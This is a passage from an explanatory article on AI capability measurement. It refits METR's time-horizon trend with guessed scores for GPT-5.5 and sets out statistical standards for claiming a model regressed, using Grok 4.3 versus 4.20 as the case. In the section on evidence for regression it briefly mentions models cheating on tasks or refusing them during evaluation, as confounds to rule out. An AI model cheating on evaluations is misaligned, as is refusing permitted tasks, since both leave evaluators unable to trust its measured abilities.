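The fifth step needs only a spreadsheet. In the five-model example, guessing a horizon of 8 hours for the missing last model gives a doubling time of 5 months, 16 hours gives 4, and 32 hours gives 3.3. Working backwards from a conclusion is often more useful. For the doubling time to be 6 months or longer, the missing model would need a horizon of about 5 hours or less, well below the previous record of 8 hours. A reader who finds that unlikely can reject a slowdown of that size without knowing the model's score.

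### Refitting METR's trend with a guess for GPT-5.5

The same method works on METR's data. METR's January comparison gives scores on the newer tasks for seven models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Adding Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12 hours, gives a doubling time of 133 days since March 2023.

GPT-5.5 has no score, but Arena had listed it by 1 May 2026, so the chart uses that date. Rough conversions from Epoch AI's index put its time horizon at 12 or 21 hours, depending on the assumed trend. The table also includes guesses of 6 hours (half the figure for Opus 4.6) for a poor result and 50 hours for a very good one. The last column shows the fit repeated with only GPT-5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

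| Assumed horizon for GPT-5.5 | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 140 days | 253 days |
| 12 hours | 133 days | 137 days |
| 21 hours | 128 days | 100 days |
| 50 hours | 121 days | 71 days |

Over three years, the missing score hardly affects the trend. Even an eightfold difference in the guess changes the doubling time by only 19 days, because the other models already span almost eight doublings. The METR author similarly notes that whether GPT-2's horizon, at the early end of the chart, was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope.

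Over nine months, the same guesses support anything from a sharp slowdown to a sharp acceleration. Without GPT-5.5, the other three models give 108 days. The missing scores therefore matter much more for a claim that progress changed pace in early 2026 than for a description of the trend since GPT-4.

These fits omit several models that METR measured, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and including them would make the short trend steadier. A trend limited to record-holders would also exclude a 6-hour result, since Opus 4.6 had already done better, so the pessimistic guess would leave the three-year figure at 133 days.

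### Evidence that would establish a regression

The best evidence that a model is worse than its predecessor would come from one evaluator giving both models the same tasks. The evaluator should test the versions that customers use and confirm that neither model ran out of tokens, refused tasks or cheated.

Using the same scaffold for both models may favour the older one if someone tuned the scaffold for it. Letting each model use its best scaffold avoids that problem but measures the model and scaffold together. Testing both ways is safer, because a decline that appears in both is hard to attribute to the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least as high as GPT-6 Astra in both setups.

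The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks and get the same result on 170 of them. Of the other 30, the old model alone solves 20 and the new model alone solves 10, so the new model's success rate is five percentage points lower. If the two were equally good, each of those 30 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5, a ten-point drop, would happen about once in 3,000 times.

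The gap of about nine points between Opus 4.5 and o3 corresponds to a roughly threefold gap in METR's time horizon. By the same conversion, a five-point drop would nearly halve the horizon, so a test with 200 tasks could miss a fairly serious decline.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the models METR tested got the same result on every attempt at a task in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, so an evaluator that wants to detect small declines needs more tasks.

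Comparing success rates at several task lengths also helps, instead of using the 50% horizon alone. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ surprisingly little at every length they examined. A fall from 15 minutes to 4 would look dramatic on METR's chart, but the change in ability might be small.

The evaluator should name the abilities it will compare before seeing the results. If two equally capable models take 20 unrelated benchmarks, the newer one will score lower on about ten, and on average one of the 20 differences will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. To claim a general decline, the evaluator should find drops in most of the abilities it named in advance. A drop on one benchmark can also be real, but the evaluator should confirm it with new tasks and then describe it as a decline in that skill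 only.

By this standard, the beta version's lower score on Epoch AI's index does not establish that Grok 4.3 is worse than Grok 4.20. An evaluator could settle the question by running the finished Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20 on the same few hundred tasks. The test would have to happen while xAI still offers both, because outsiders can't run a withdrawn model whose weights were never published.
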